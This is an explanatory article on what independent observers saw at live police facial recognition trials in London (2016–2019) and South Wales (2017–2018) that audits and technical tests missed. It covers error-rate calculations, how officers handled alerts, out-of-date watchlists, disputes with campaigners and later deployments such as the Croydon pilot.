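# Independent observers at live trials of AI systems: what they see that audits miss

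## What an independent observer does, and how that differs from an audit

An independent observer at a live trial of an AI system is an outsider who watches people use the system on real tasks, records what happens, and publishes an account without needing approval from the developer or the organisation running the trial. Police forces, hospitals and car companies began trying AI systems on the public in the second half of the 2010s, and outsiders sometimes observed these trials. Their accounts sometimes disagree with two more familiar kinds of evidence, audits and technical tests.

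Police use of live facial recognition shows the difference. Cameras compare the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, a set of images of people the police are looking for, and the software issues an alert when it finds a likely match. A human is then supposed to judge the alert before anyone acts on it. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO, 2025), audited South Wales Police and Gwent Police and confirmed that trained staff oversaw the system and that software alone made no decisions. *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service’s Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) covers an earlier trial in London. Briefings there told officers that a match was not enough to identify anyone, but Fussey, the sociologist who observed the trial, saw a "presumption to intervene" once an alert came up. These were different forces in different years, so the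 findings do not contradict each other. The auditors established that a safeguard existed and that staff were trained in it, while Fussey saw how a similar safeguard worked in practice when officers had to respond to an alert.

### Audit, technical test, field trial, observation

An audit examines documents, records or system outputs against set criteria, away from the moment of use. It produces findings on compliance and, usually, a list of things to put right. Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight* reports that the ICO's audits of five police forces led to 107 recommendations, all of which the forces accepted at least in part. Few observers have that much influence. But the ICO described its Welsh audit as a "snapshot in time", concerned more with governance and the handling of personal information than with the technology. An audit also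 need not coincide with a period of use. Essex Police logged its last live deployment on 26 August 2025, according to Biometric Update's *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex police trial*, and the auditors came in November.

A technical test measures a system's error rates on prepared data or under arranged conditions. In 2023 the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's measurement institute, tested the Metropolitan Police's software by placing 400 volunteers in a crowd of roughly 130,000 people. It counted wrong matches for different ethnic groups at several settings of the threshold, the similarity score above which the software issues an alert. People in this field use these terms loosely, and Gikay (2025), in *Policing Facial Recognition*, calls this exercise an audit, but it was a test in the sense used here. It could give the police a good deal of information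 about the software but none about what an officer would do with an alert.

In a field trial, an organisation uses a system on real tasks and real people for a limited time, partly to learn how it performs. This normally produces an operating record, such as counts of alerts and arrests, along with anything else the organisation thinks to write down. Fussey and Murray preferred the term "test deployments" to "trials" for London, because the testing took place inside live police operations.

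In-situ observation means watching and recording a system and its users on site as they work. It produces mostly prose, such as field notes, records of conversations with staff, and accounts of the order of events between an alert and a stop. An observer can learn why an officer rejected the software's suggestion, where a log might show only that no stop followed. But an observer covers few sites on few days, and people who know that someone is watching may behave differently.

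### Work as written and work as done

Safety science gives a reason to expect observers to find something new. *From Safety-I to Safety-II*, a white paper on patient safety (Hollnagel, Wears and Braithwaite, 2015), distinguishes Work-As-Imagined, what should happen under normal working conditions, from Work-As-Done, what actually happens. It traces the belief that the two coincide to Frederick Taylor's Scientific Management of 1911. Taylor's followers timed the movements in a job, worked out the best method, and had workers carry it out. On a factory line, work as imagined and work as done can nearly coincide.

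Hollnagel and colleagues argue that nobody fully understands how a whole hospital functions, and that it changes before anyone can finish describing it, so written instructions are always incomplete. The instructions are often too long as well. Hollnagel and colleagues give the example of a clinical guideline on a common complaint, such as headache or asthma, which may run to fifty pages or more. An emergency doctor who read and applied all of it for every patient would have almost no time left to treat anyone. So doctors adjust, using what fits the case and the time they have, and mostly it goes well. The paper argues that the same adjustments also explain the bad outcomes. If so, an investigator who opens the file only after an accident will misunderstand the accident, because the file does not cover the ordinary days when staff did much the same thing and nothing went wrong.

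Automation does not remove the problem. Hollnagel and colleagues quote Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that a designer who tries to eliminate the operator still leaves the operator with the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate. In face recognition, the software compares thousands of faces, but the officer still has to deal with a blurred image and a crowd, and decide within a few seconds. Requiring a careful decision in the procedure does not give the officer time to make one. The white paper's practical advice is to leave the desk and go to where the work happens.

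This is an argument, and the white paper gives no estimate of how wide the gap is in any particular workplace. Hollnagel and colleagues expect little need for adjustment in well-engineered settings such as manufacturing, where the gap should therefore be narrow, and a great deal in health care. An observer watching a parts-sorting machine might well see nothing that an auditor would have missed. Street policing and hospital work are much more promising settings for observers.

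Observers can also misjudge what they see. A contributor to SKYbrary, an aviation-safety library, points out that anyone who looks mainly for differences between the written and the actual work, and assumes the written version is correct, will see only deviations. A nurse who skips a step the software requires may be careless, or may be using a workaround, an unofficial step or omission that lets staff get the job done despite the system or the rules. The patient may be better off for the workaround. The observer has to find out why the nurse skipped the step, usually by asking.

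### Grades of independence

An observer is independent here if their pay, access and right to publish do not depend on the developer or the operating organisation approving the findings. Few people meet all three conditions, which is a reason to ask about each one separately instead of accepting or rejecting the label "independent".

Fussey and Murray, both academics at the University of Essex, were independent of the Metropolitan Police in funding and publication. The Economic and Social Research Council, a public funder, paid for their work, although Thompson (2019), in *MPS facial recognition system inaccurate in four out of five cases*, wrongly told trade press readers that the force had commissioned the report. The force saw a draft so that it could point out factual errors and exercise a right of reply, but chose not to reply. The researchers depended on the force for access to its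 control rooms. It gave them generous access and turned down no request to speak to its staff. But the research began after the fourth of ten deployments, too late to examine in detail how the force had decided to hold a trial.

In South Wales, by contrast, the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, paid for most of the police force's trial and made an independent evaluation a condition of the grant, as Fussey and Murray note. An evaluator paid from the programme's own budget is in a weaker position than one with outside funding, but the condition guaranteed that an evaluation would take place.

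Regulators have public money and legal standing, and the forces they examine value their verdict. Computer Weekly reported that a chief superintendent responsible for digital services in South Wales and Gwent welcomed the ICO's audit as "independent assurance". But ICO's *Essex Police* (2026) describes an audit carried out with the force's consent, and the regulator published a summary for South Wales and Gwent. A regulator's remit can also be smaller than the public believes. The Metropolitan Police said that three agencies, including the Biometrics Commissioner, monitored and regulated its face recognition. When Fussey and Murray met the Commissioner, his office told them that this was outside its statutory remit.

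Campaigners can watch a trial from the street without anyone's permission. Two civil liberties groups, Liberty and Big Brother Watch, attended almost all of the London deployments and saw many of the encounters between officers and the people the software had flagged. They could not see into the control room, and both were involved in legal action against police use of the technology, which gave them more reason to record failures than successes. Fussey and Murray interviewed both groups and disclosed the litigation, which seems the right way to use such witnesses. Journalists are in a similar position, though their incentives come from editors rather than litigation. They can watch from the street or accept an invitation on the host's terms, and they seldom stay long.

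A developer's own researchers may be able to read the logs and question the engineer who built a feature, which very few outsiders can do. But they aren't independent, because their employer pays them and can decide whether to publish their findings. Findings they publish against their employer's interest deserve a good deal of weight, while favorable ones need confirmation from a second source.

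### Volunteers or the public

What an observer can see depends on the kind of trial. *From ‘wild west’ to ‘responsible’ AI testing ‘in-the-wild’* (Yeung and Li, 2025) compared face recognition trials in four places and found two quite different activities, both called trials. In Berlin and Nice, the authorities mainly tested whether the software could recognise volunteers. In London and South Wales, the police searched for wanted people among members of the public who had not agreed to take part.

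| Place | When and how much | Whose faces the software looked for | Could the testers count the faces it missed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| London | 2016–2019, ten operations | People the police wanted, and some broader categories | No |
| South Wales | 2017–2020, 69 operations | People the police wanted, and some broader categories | No |
| Berlin | 2017–2018, one railway station | 312 volunteers, then 201 | Yes |
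| Nice | Three days in 2019, one carnival entrance | Volunteers, only eight of them for the identity-check part | In principle |

Yeung and Li explain the difference by distinguishing functional performance, which is whether the software matches faces correctly, from operational effectiveness, which is whether using it achieves what the organisation wants. The Berlin trial was suited to measuring functional performance. Each volunteer carried a transmitter, so the testers knew when one had passed a camera and could record misses as well as false matches. In a police operation, there is no record of a wanted person who walks past without setting off an alert, so nobody can work out what share of wanted people the software catches.

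The Berlin trial could not show what officers do with an alert, because nobody was going to arrest the volunteers. Only the police operations showed that, and only they raised the question of whether an officer may lawfully stop someone because of an alert. Observers have the most to see in these operations, which also carry the greatest risk to the public. Yeung and Li doubt that "trial" is a fair word for exercises that ended in real arrests. They also don't think the operations showed everyday policing, because the forces had large numbers of officers standing by to chase alerts, unlike on a normal shift.

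Yeung and Li object mainly to what the organisers left out. None of the four trials was explicitly intended to identify and evaluate harm. Yeung says in the University of Birmingham's *Police facial recognition trials resemble a ‘Wild West’ with inadequate safeguards* that past trials "failed to take into account the socio-technical impacts" (the effects of the software together with the people and institutions around it) and produced no clear evidence of operational benefit. In London, a number of interferences with people's rights came to light only because a sociologist and a lawyer had studied the operations independently. The organisers also hadn't decided beforehand what would count as success, which made success easy to announce. The mayor of Nice declared the trial there a success based on that small sample. The German interior ministry announced 80% accuracy for Berlin, although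 the figures Yeung and Li cite range from 12% to 65.8%. They want organisers to fix the purpose and measures and complete a legal assessment before a trial begins. Otherwise, they fear, trials become "show trials" that get the public used to a technology the police have already chosen.

*Response to the UK Government’s Consultation on New Legal Framework* (Gikay, 2026) takes the opposing view, arguing that bans or moratoria would have denied the police "valuable experience" of using face recognition safely. Gikay includes in that experience more than 900 arrests of wanted people in a single year and two independent studies of whether the software treats demographic groups equally. He says that forbidding the use of the technology would also prevent people from gathering the evidence needed for good rules and safeguards against bias. His earlier paper, *Regulating Use by Law Enforcement Authorities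 of Live Facial Recognition Technology*, proposed adjusting the existing law incrementally.

Gikay is responding to people who called for a ban or a pause, including Fussey and Murray in a later book. He does not mention Yeung and Li, and his objection applies only partly to their position. They have considerable sympathy for a ban on the technology, but they think properly run field trials are a good way to check police claims. Gikay is right that a volunteer test like Berlin's could never have taught officers how to handle a stop. It is harder to say whether years of operations are evidence of *safe* use. The arrest total helps less than it seems to, because we cannot tell from it how many wanted people walked past or how many of those arrested the police would have found anyway.

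Gikay's own account gives a better example of the difficulty. He writes that, officially, live face recognition has never led to a false arrest in the UK. He adds that one person has gone to court over a prolonged stop after a mistaken match. The police did not record that stop as a false arrest, and he grants that statistics alone do not capture how the technology affects people. The High Court ruled on the challenge, Thompson v. Met Police, in 2026. According to Tech Policy Press' *Britain's facial recognition boom runs on police policy, not statute*, the judges decided the case on the force's general policy, not on what had happened to Thompson.

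## Face recognition in London, 2018 to 2019

The judges who ruled on the Metropolitan Police (the Met) policy in 2026 did not address what had happened to the man who brought the case. Fussey had gone to London's trials mainly to see encounters like his. The Met held ten test deployments between 2016 and 2019, and Fussey watched the last six in full: two at the Westfield shopping centre in Stratford in June and July 2018, two in Soho on consecutive days that December, and two in Romford town centre early in 2019.

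Fussey spent most of his time in the control room with the officers who judged the alerts. He also talked to the teams who made the stops, and attended the briefing before each deployment and the debriefing afterwards. The deployments took place over eight months, so he could go back to the officers when an answer puzzled him. Murray, a lawyer, examined the force's legal and planning documents. Fussey and Murray made sure that they and the Met's technical evaluators used the same statistics, so the later dispute was about how to interpret the numbers.

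### From watchlist to identity check

Officers began compiling the watchlist days before the cameras went up. They usually started from a database of warrants, which held names and dates of birth but no photographs. They then searched other police systems for a custody photograph and details of the offence, retyping information from one system into the next and sometimes taking a screenshot of a photograph and cropping it by hand. Software from the Japanese company NEC then turned each photograph into a digital signature, a set of numbers describing the face.

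On the day, two cameras filmed everyone who walked through a stretch of street or shopping centre. The software picked out each face, computed its signature, compared that with every signature on the watchlist, and gave each comparison a similarity score between 0 and 1. The Met set the threshold for an alert at 0.55, as the manufacturer recommended. A higher threshold produces fewer alerts, and each is more likely to be right, but the software misses more of the people the police want.

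When a score reached 0.55, an alert appeared in the control room, which was a van except in Stratford, where it was a room near the cameras. The screen showed the camera image beside the watchlist photograph. An officer compared the two and decided, on the balance of probability, whether they showed the same person. This step, called adjudication, exists partly because the Data Protection Act 2018 generally forbids the police to take a significant decision about someone by automated means alone. An officer who accepted the match radioed a description to colleagues on the street. They looked for the person, explained that the system had produced an alert, and asked for a name and proof of identity. Most people produced a document. If someone didn't, officers could take their fingerprints with a portable scanner. They could arrest anyone who refused and check their identity at a police station.

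Fussey and Murray use this sequence to indicate how the process was meant to run. In practice, officers often did several steps at once or in a different order.

### What became of the alerts

The software issued 46 alerts over the six deployments. Three came before the street teams were in position, and one was a second alert for a boy whom officers had already stopped that afternoon. Officers rejected 16 of the remaining 42 as not credible and tried to stop the person in the other 26 cases. They lost four people in the crowd and checked the identity of the other 22. The software had matched 14 of them to the wrong person and eight to the right one.

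| Deployment | Watchlist size | Alerts counted | Rejected by officers | Lost in the crowd | Checked and wrong | Checked and right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford, 28 June 2018 | 489 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Stratford, 26 July 2018 | 306 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Soho, 17 December 2018 | 2,226 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Soho, 18 December 2018 | 2,226 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Romford, 31 January 2019 | 2,401 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
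| Romford, 14 February 2019 | 1,996 | 15 | 6 | 1 | 5 | 3 |
| All six | | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

There is little evidence in the figures that a longer watchlist would produce more matches, though some planners argued this during the trials and lengthened the lists on that basis. The same list of 2,226 people produced five alerts on one day in Soho and nine on the next.

"Right" in the last column means only that the software had recognised the face. Seven of those eight stops ended in an arrest. The eighth person was a 15-year-old whose case the courts had already dealt with, so he should no longer have been on the list. Police also made an arrest after one of the wrong matches. A fingerprint scan confirmed the person's identity, and they were wanted for offences of a kind that the watchlist did not cover.

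### 81% and one in a thousand

Fussey and Murray wrote that eight of the system's 42 matches were "verifiably correct", and warned readers against concluding that the software had been right only eight times. Of the 22 people whose identity was checked, 14, or 64%, were the wrong person. Nobody checked the 16 people whom officers decided to leave alone or the four who disappeared, so the share of wrong matches overall was somewhere between 33% and 81%. It was probably nearer the top of that range, since some of the rejected matches were plainly absurd, including two that paired a passer-by with someone of the other sex. News reports said the system had been wrong 81% of the time, by counting every unconfirmed match as an error. Thompson, writing for the police trade press, told readers that four out of five people identified as possible suspects were innocent, which the study doesn't establish.

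The Met preferred to divide the number of errors by the number of faces the software had processed. Thompson reports that the error rate in the six trials was 0.1% by that measure.

Both figures can be true of the same deployment. Suppose 10,000 people walk past a camera and three of them are on the watchlist. The software correctly flags two of the three and wrongly flags ten other people. Those ten false alerts are 0.1% of the faces scanned but 83% of the 12 alerts. If 30 people on the watchlist walked past instead and the software performed equally well, it would correctly flag about 20 of them and still wrongly flag about ten others, so only a third of its alerts would be wrong.

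Suppose *N* people pass the cameras and *W* of them are on the watchlist. If the software flags a share *T* of those on the watchlist (the true positive identification rate) and a share *F* of everyone else (the false positive identification rate), the expected share of wrong alerts is roughly *F*(*N* − *W*) / [*F*(*N* − *W*) + *TW*]. When *W* is tiny compared with *N*, as it is on almost any street, even a very small *F* can produce more wrong alerts than right ones. Early in 2020 the Met took its cameras to Oxford Circus, and The Verge Today's *London’s Metropolitan Police scanned 8,600 people’s faces without their consent last week* reports eight alerts, one of them correct. The seven wrong alerts were 88% of all alerts (the story printed 86%) and 0.08% of the 8,600 faces scanned.

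Others calculated the error rate differently. Big Brother Watch had claimed that 98% of police matches nationally were false, apparently by comparing all alerts with the identities that officers later confirmed. The evaluators of the South Wales trials counted an alert as false if the operator judged it false, which would give London a rate of 38%. Fussey and Murray did not choose between the methods, but they pointed out a weakness in the South Wales one. London officers had judged 26 alerts credible, and only eight of those were confirmed as correct, so the officers' judgment was a poor test of the software's accuracy.

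The right denominator depends on who is using the figure. For someone deciding whether to walk past the van, the rate per face is useful because it gives the chance of a mistaken alert. An officer looking at an alert needs to know how often alerts are wrong, and would be badly misled by "one in a thousand". This confusion arose in practice at the first Stratford briefing, where an officer told the teams that the technology was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

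### What the Met measured, and how it replied

The Met's technical team evaluated the same deployments and published its work with the National Physical Laboratory in 2020. Alongside the operational watchlist, it ran a "blue list" of police officers, technical staff and others involved in the trials. This let it check whether the software missed people known to have walked past, which the police operation had no way of doing. In April 2019, after the public deployments had ended, the force ran a trial with a watchlist made up entirely of volunteers. Members of the evaluation team told Fussey and his colleague that they had learned only a limited amount about policing from it.

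The National Physical Laboratory (2023) then tested the software again on a larger scale, using Home Office money awarded to the Met. It examined the live system and two other police uses of face recognition. According to Counter Terror Business' *Research investigates use of Live Facial Recognition in Met*, with the threshold at 0.6 or above, the software found 89% of the people it should have and wrongly flagged 0.017% of the others, or about one in 6,000. At some settings, the testers found no statistically significant difference between demographic groups.

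Some of the poor record of 2018 and 2019 may therefore have come from the threshold. Fussey and Murray printed the similarity score behind every alert in Soho and Romford. Of the 37 alerts in the table for those four days, only nine scored 0.60 or higher. Six of the nine were confirmed as correct and one as wrong, and officers rejected the other two without a check. A threshold of 0.60 would have removed eight of the nine mistaken stops, but it would also have lost two correct matches. The sample is small, and scores from the version of the software that the laboratory tested later may not mean quite the same thing. Still, technical tests are good at finding this sort of effect, and they don't need an observer at the trial to do so.

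Duncan Ball, a deputy assistant commissioner at the Met, said publicly that the force was "extremely disappointed with the negative and unbalanced tone" of the study and that the deployments had succeeded in identifying wanted offenders. Thompson does not quote him disputing any particular observation. The seven arrests from correct matches partly support his claim of success, but they don't show whether the officers used the alerts well, which was most of what Fussey had gone to find out.

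### Inside the control room

In Stratford, officers accepted every alert they could act on, and all of those alerts were wrong. Officers first overruled the software at 13:28 on 17 December, about midway through the third deployment Fussey watched, when it matched a passer-by with a photograph of a much older woman. They rejected matches more often after that. Fussey and Murray suggest that officers were growing more confident in their own judgement and more critical of the technology.

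A full log of decisions would also have shown this run of acceptances, but an observer could see some of the reasons for it. The briefings told officers that human judgement was critical but, in at least two cases, also told them how accurate the software was. The street teams in Stratford stood directly beneath the cameras or a few metres behind them, so a flagged person reached them within seconds, and the control room had to decide in that time. Moving the teams further away would have allowed more time, but the officers would have lost more people in the crowd. The work was also often dull. The second Stratford deployment produced a single alert in ten hours, and Fussey and Murray describe bored officers who suddenly had something to do. The officers judged the match credible, lost the person, found them again on the shopping centre's security cameras, and carried out an identity check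 on the wrong person. One case can't show that boredom caused the mistake, so Fussey and Murray suggest measuring whether officers accept more alerts after a long quiet spell.

On the second day in Soho, two officers were watching the same screen when an alert came up. One began comparing the images and gradually came to think that the ages were too different. The other had already left the van and stopped the man. The match was correct, the only one confirmed that day, and led to an arrest. In a record of outcomes, this would appear as a success for the system, even though the officer comparing the images had played no part in the stop and was leaning towards rejecting the match. Fussey and Murray note that an officer who ran out after every alert that day would mostly have been chasing the wrong people.

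Elsewhere, control room officers radioed a description to the street while they were still deciding whether the match was right. They did this to give themselves time to think and to let their colleagues keep the person in sight, but an attempted stop followed every time, even when the control room decided against the match. At the last Romford deployment, the officers in the van adopted a working rule that the street team should intervene if they disagreed about an alert. The "presumption to intervene" came about in this way, without being written into a procedure.

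Equipment failures made it harder for officers to check matches and find the people flagged. On the first day in Soho, the radio and tablets failed just as an alert arrived, and the adjudicating officer decided very quickly and ran after the person himself. The match was wrong, and a slower look at the two images later showed important differences. The next day, a camera caught only a man's face at the bottom of the frame. Image transmission was down, so officers had to describe him by radio as a man in his twenties with blond hair, and colleagues searching a Christmas crowd in Leicester Square never found him. In Romford, the description was a black coat with a fur hood, which could have fit many people on the coldest day of the winter.

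### Handheld devices in Romford

The force had issued tablets to the street teams from the start, but the teams hardly used them before Romford, where the force replaced them with phone-sized devices. Both were meant to add a safeguard by letting an officer on the street compare the two images with the person and reject a match that the control room had accepted.

The devices had no threshold. They listed possible matches from the highest score down, including some that scored below 0.55 and would never have produced an alert in the van. They also received each alert at the same moment as the control room, so the officers standing next to the passer-by began judging it at the same time as the control room, but with less filtered information.

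On at least five occasions at the second Romford deployment, street officers made the deciding choice to stop someone. Two of the five were correct matches and ended in arrests, and three were wrong. The van team had judged one of the two correct matches not credible, so the street officers' independence was useful in that case. However, Fussey and Murray found that street officers with devices never turned down a stop the control room had asked for, and frequently overruled its decisions to let someone go. Because the second check only added stops, it did not protect anyone from being stopped by mistake. An auditor who read the force's evaluation plan would have found two stages of human review and might well have approved.

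One of the three people wrongly stopped was a 14-year-old boy in school uniform. The alert had scored 0.56. Five plainclothes officers surrounded him about 20 metres from the van and led him by the wrists into a side street, where an identity check showed he was not the person on the watchlist. The control room had meanwhile decided the match wasn't credible. One of the researchers saw the stop from close by and later reviewed a video of it. Fussey and Murray describe the boy as visibly distressed, and report that a woman then shouted at the officers for treating a child this way. In a table of results, this stop is one false positive among 14. Senior officers who discussed such incidents afterwards seemed well aware of the problem, and more than one said it was hard for people of their rank to tell uniformed officers how to behave on the street.

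In *'Assisted' Facial Recognition and the Reinvention of Suspicion and Discretion*, Fussey, Davies and Innes later used this kind of evidence, together with evidence from Wales, to argue that the technology should be called "assisted" rather than "automated" facial recognition.

### People who avoided the cameras

The Met held that people should be able to consent to the cameras, and it put up signs and handed out leaflets. People who read a sign usually had a few seconds before they walked into view, but on the first morning in Soho they reached the signs only after the cameras had filmed them. In Stratford, the shortest free route around the cameras took an extra 18 minutes.

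Some people turned back or covered their faces, and officers' instructions about them changed between deployments. In Stratford, officers were told that turning around was "not an indicator of suspicion", but also that it showed the technology was disrupting crime. In Soho, they were told to consider stopping anyone who intentionally avoided the cameras. In Romford, they were told to use their discretion, and the arrests began there.

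Officers arrested eight people at the first Romford deployment, but only two of the arrests followed an alert from the cameras on the van. One person had pulled down a hood while walking past, and an officer photographed them with a handheld device, which returned a correct match for a serious offence. Two people ran down a side street after passing the information boards, and another avoided the van. Officers searched all three and arrested them for drug offences. The remaining two were suspected shoplifters whom security guards had caught in a nearby shopping centre. Attributing all eight arrests to face recognition would therefore include much ordinary policing. The arrests took up so many officers that the force had to end the deployment early, at about half past four. Fussey and Murray treat this as a clear case of the police operation taking priority over the trial. They also point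 out that a researcher would normally regard someone who walks away as having declined to take part.

### Old watchlists

In its published data protection assessment, the Met promised to review each watchlist no more than two days before using it. Officers compiled the Soho watchlist nearly two weeks ahead, and they had so much retyping to do that they could hardly have kept to the two-day limit. The force removed this wording from the assessment before the Romford trial.

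The first person correctly matched in Soho was on the watchlist for serious violent offences, but told the officers that the courts had already dealt with the matter. The more up-to-date national database showed a lesser offence, malicious communications, and the officers arrested the person for that. Fussey and Murray doubt that this offence would have put anyone on the watchlist. The 15-year-old in Romford, whose case was also finished, set off the cameras twice in one afternoon.

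At two of the deployments, officers said that records had gone straight onto the watchlist from the Met's crime reporting database, which includes unfiltered statements from victims and witnesses. Others in the force denied this. The researchers recorded both accounts but did not establish which was correct.

A competent auditor could have caught much of this by comparing the date of the list with the promise. An auditor could also have caught another mismatch that Fussey and Murray found. The Soho briefings explained that violent offences clustered at weekends between 11 pm and 4 am, but the cameras ran on a Monday and a Tuesday from roughly 8 am to 4 pm. The force's reasons included the availability of officers and a wish to test the cameras in daylight.

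### Where the police and the campaigners disagree

Big Brother Watch's account of events on the street sometimes conflicts with that of the police. At the debriefing after the Soho trial, police told the researchers that officers had stopped nobody for avoiding the cameras. Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, said that she and her colleagues had seen officers check the identity of a young man who had pulled a scarf over his face against the cold, and that the check made him late for work. Fussey had mainly been watching the control room. He and Murray suggest that the debriefing may have taken place before all the reports had come in, but they do not resolve the contradiction.

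The best-known dispute is over a man in Romford who covered his face and was fined £90. Carlo said that he had been fined for having a scarf over his mouth and chin and that the police had goaded him. The police said that he had become aggressive and abusive and that the fine was the standard response. One of the researchers watched unreleased media footage, which showed both sides escalating the confrontation. It also showed that, early in the encounter, an officer photographed the man with a handheld device, told him so while pressing the shutter, and checked his face against the watchlist without waiting for an answer. Neither party had emphasized this check, which produced no match.

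Some campaigners also said that the police gave out very few leaflets, but the researchers regularly saw officers handing them out. They also saw officers explain the trial to passers-by at length and calm people down. The researchers are more credible for reporting this in a study so critical of the force.

### Croydon and the position in 2026

The Met began using the system operationally in February 2020, again in Stratford. Siân Berry, then a Green member of the London Assembly, went to observe. In *The unchecked expansion of live facial recognition technology in London*, Garbett (2026) counts three deployments in 2020 and 231 in 2025. Garbett, also a Green Assembly member, wants the Met to stop using the technology. Most of her figures come from the Met or from the mayor's written answers.

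The Met's reported error rate has fallen a long way. The BBC's *'No arrests from false facial recognition alerts'* gives the force's rate for the year to September 2025 as 0.0003% of more than three million faces, or about ten people. Eight of the ten were black. The force said that the sample was very small and the imbalance not statistically significant. Big Brother Watch's *The Met Police’s use of live facial recognition branded “chilling” by campaigners* (2025) quotes a legal officer who called it "disturbing" that 80% of the innocent people flagged were black. The two percentages again use different denominators, and neither settles the question of bias. Chance alone would produce eight or more black people out of ten about one time in 18 if half the people who walked past were black, but only about once in 2,400 if a quarter were. The make-up of the watchlist also matters, because software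 of this kind tends to confuse people with others from the same demographic group.

Few of the people officers now stop seem to have been matched by mistake. Garbett reports 1,130 arrests in 2025 and another 925 people stopped with no further action. If there were only about ten false alerts in a year, nearly all of those 925 must have been people who were matched correctly but whom officers had no grounds to arrest, rather like the 15-year-old in Romford. An accuracy test would count all of these matches as successes.

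In October 2025 the Met started a six-month pilot in Croydon, south London, with cameras fixed to lampposts instead of a van. Some officers watched the feeds remotely while others waited on the street. The Metropolitan Police's *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot* reports more than 170 arrests and a 10.5% fall in local crime from the same period a year earlier. Manx Radio's *Met Police touts success of live facial recognition trial* adds that more than 470,000 people walked past the cameras over 24 operations, with one false alert. Officers spoke to the person wrongly flagged and let them go.

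If the count of one false alert is right, the old dispute hardly matters here. One is a tiny fraction of 470,000 faces and, with more than 170 arrests, must be a small fraction of the alerts too. But the count depends on what the force treated as a false alert. In the 2018 and 2019 trials, officers rejected 16 matches that nobody ever verified, and the summary results from Croydon don't make clear whether a match that an officer dismisses on the screen counts as false. The fall in crime is weaker evidence, because a comparison with the previous year can't separate the effect of the cameras from other changes in Croydon.

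Arrests depend on much more than accuracy. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) describes a £320,000 trial by London's rail police that scanned more than 500,000 faces. The trial produced only one false match, but no arrests came directly from the technology.

Outsiders have had little chance to check the Croydon results. *England* (2026), from the civil liberties group Statewatch, reported in June that the Met had not released the full evaluation. In reply to a freedom of information request, the force said its next annual report, due around October 2026, would cover the pilot. Nobody seems to have published an account from inside the Croydon control room like the one Fussey gave of the vans. Such an account would be harder to produce now, because the officers judging the alerts no longer sit a few metres from those making the stops, so one observer can't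 watch both.

The Metropolitan Police plans to put fixed cameras in the West End and Soho by the end of 2026, according to SC Media's *London police to expand live facial recognition use* (2026). Big Brother Watch wants it to hold off until Parliament has legislated. Mark Rowley, the commissioner, argues in Digital Journal's *London police to extend use of live facial recognition, drones* (2026) that policing will fail if the police aren't allowed to use technology to keep pace with criminals. The government has promised a law and a single regulator for police face recognition. Statewatch reports that the force is also running a new trial of handheld devices, this time under the name "Operator-Initiated Facial Recognition".

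## Face recognition in South Wales, 2017 to 2018

South Wales Police first used live facial recognition on a large scale when Cardiff hosted the Champions League football final in June 2017. The force bought the software from NEC, which also supplied the Met. Davies, Innes and Dawson followed the trial until March 2018 for Cardiff University and reported their findings in *An Evaluation of South Wales Police's Use of Automated Facial Recognition* (2018). The force often had several vans out at once, so the researchers, unlike Fussey at London's single site, couldn't follow every alert through to the end of a stop. They moved between vans and relied on police records for what they missed.

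Fussey and colleagues report 35 hours of observation over seven deployments. The appendix to the 2018 evaluation instead lists about 37 hours at live deployments and another eight with a team that searched for suspects in old crime-scene images. The researchers also sat in on training, surveyed operators and ran a small field test. For their figures, they compared two records of each deployment, a file in which the software saved every alert with its similarity score and a logbook in which operators were told to note whether they thought each alert was correct.

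### Money and access

The Home Office had required the evaluation, but the Cardiff researchers received the money for it through South Wales Police, as Fussey and colleagues disclose. According to Cardiff University's *Universities' Police Science Institute*, the researchers' institute began in 2007 as a partnership with the same force and has secured more than £5 million from policing and government agencies. These ties make the researchers less independent than Fussey and Murray.

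The force let the researchers into its vans and training sessions but never told them exactly how it chose people for the watchlists. After they delivered an interim report on the Champions League, the supplier, NEC, offered the force a new algorithm, so the later part of the evaluation covers a system that the earlier part had helped to change. The researchers still published many findings that were unfavourable to the force and NEC.

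### Results under two algorithms

NEC's original algorithm produced 2,710 alerts at the events for which the researchers had complete data, and operators judged 94 (3%) of the alerts correct. The replacement produced 146 alerts, and operators judged 38 (26%) correct.

| Event | Algorithm | Threshold | Alerts | Judged correct | Judged wrong | No clear decision recorded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
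| Champions League, 4 days | Old | 0.55 | 2,632 | 78 | 1,916 | 638 |
| Elvis festival, 2 days | Old | 0.60 | 18 | 11 | 7 | 0 |
| Boxing match | Mostly old | 0.57 | 60 | 5 | 39 | 16 |
| Autumn rugby, 4 matches | New | 0.57 | 91 | 13 | 48 | 30 |
| Kasabian concert | New | Not given | 7 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Six Nations rugby, 3 matches | New | 0.59 | 48 | 22 | 22 | 4 |

The new algorithm doesn't explain the whole improvement. The Champions League accounted for 97% of the old algorithm's alerts. At the other two events included in its total, operators accepted 16 of 78 alerts, or 21%, which is not far below the new algorithm's 26%. By then the force had raised the threshold and stopped using poor photographs.

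Observation gave better evidence for the new algorithm. At the boxing match in October 2017, the force ran it on one laptop alongside the old algorithm, and both used the same camera feeds. A researcher saw the new algorithm issue alerts that the old one missed and detect faces for longer as the daylight faded.

### What "correct" meant

"Correct" here meant only correct in the operator's opinion, and the researchers could find no clear decision for about a quarter of the alerts under each algorithm.

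For the Six Nations matches in early 2018, the force introduced a logbook with a column for the outcome of each alert. Operators accepted 22 of the 48 alerts, which Davies and colleagues report as a true positive rate of 46%. But only five of those 22 led to the arrest of the right person. Another seven led officers to stop someone who was not on the watchlist, and the other ten had no clear outcome. So between five and 15 of the accepted alerts were correct, or 10% to 31% of all 48. Operators were wrong in seven of the 12 cases with a clear outcome, compared with 14 of 22 in London.

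The police and the evaluators also counted alerts differently. In reply to a freedom of information request, the force said 173 of 2,470 Champions League alerts were correct, while Davies and colleagues counted 78 correct alerts out of 2,632. The evaluators also credit the new algorithm with 14 arrests, but four of these seem to come from two police operations whose alerts are not among the 146.

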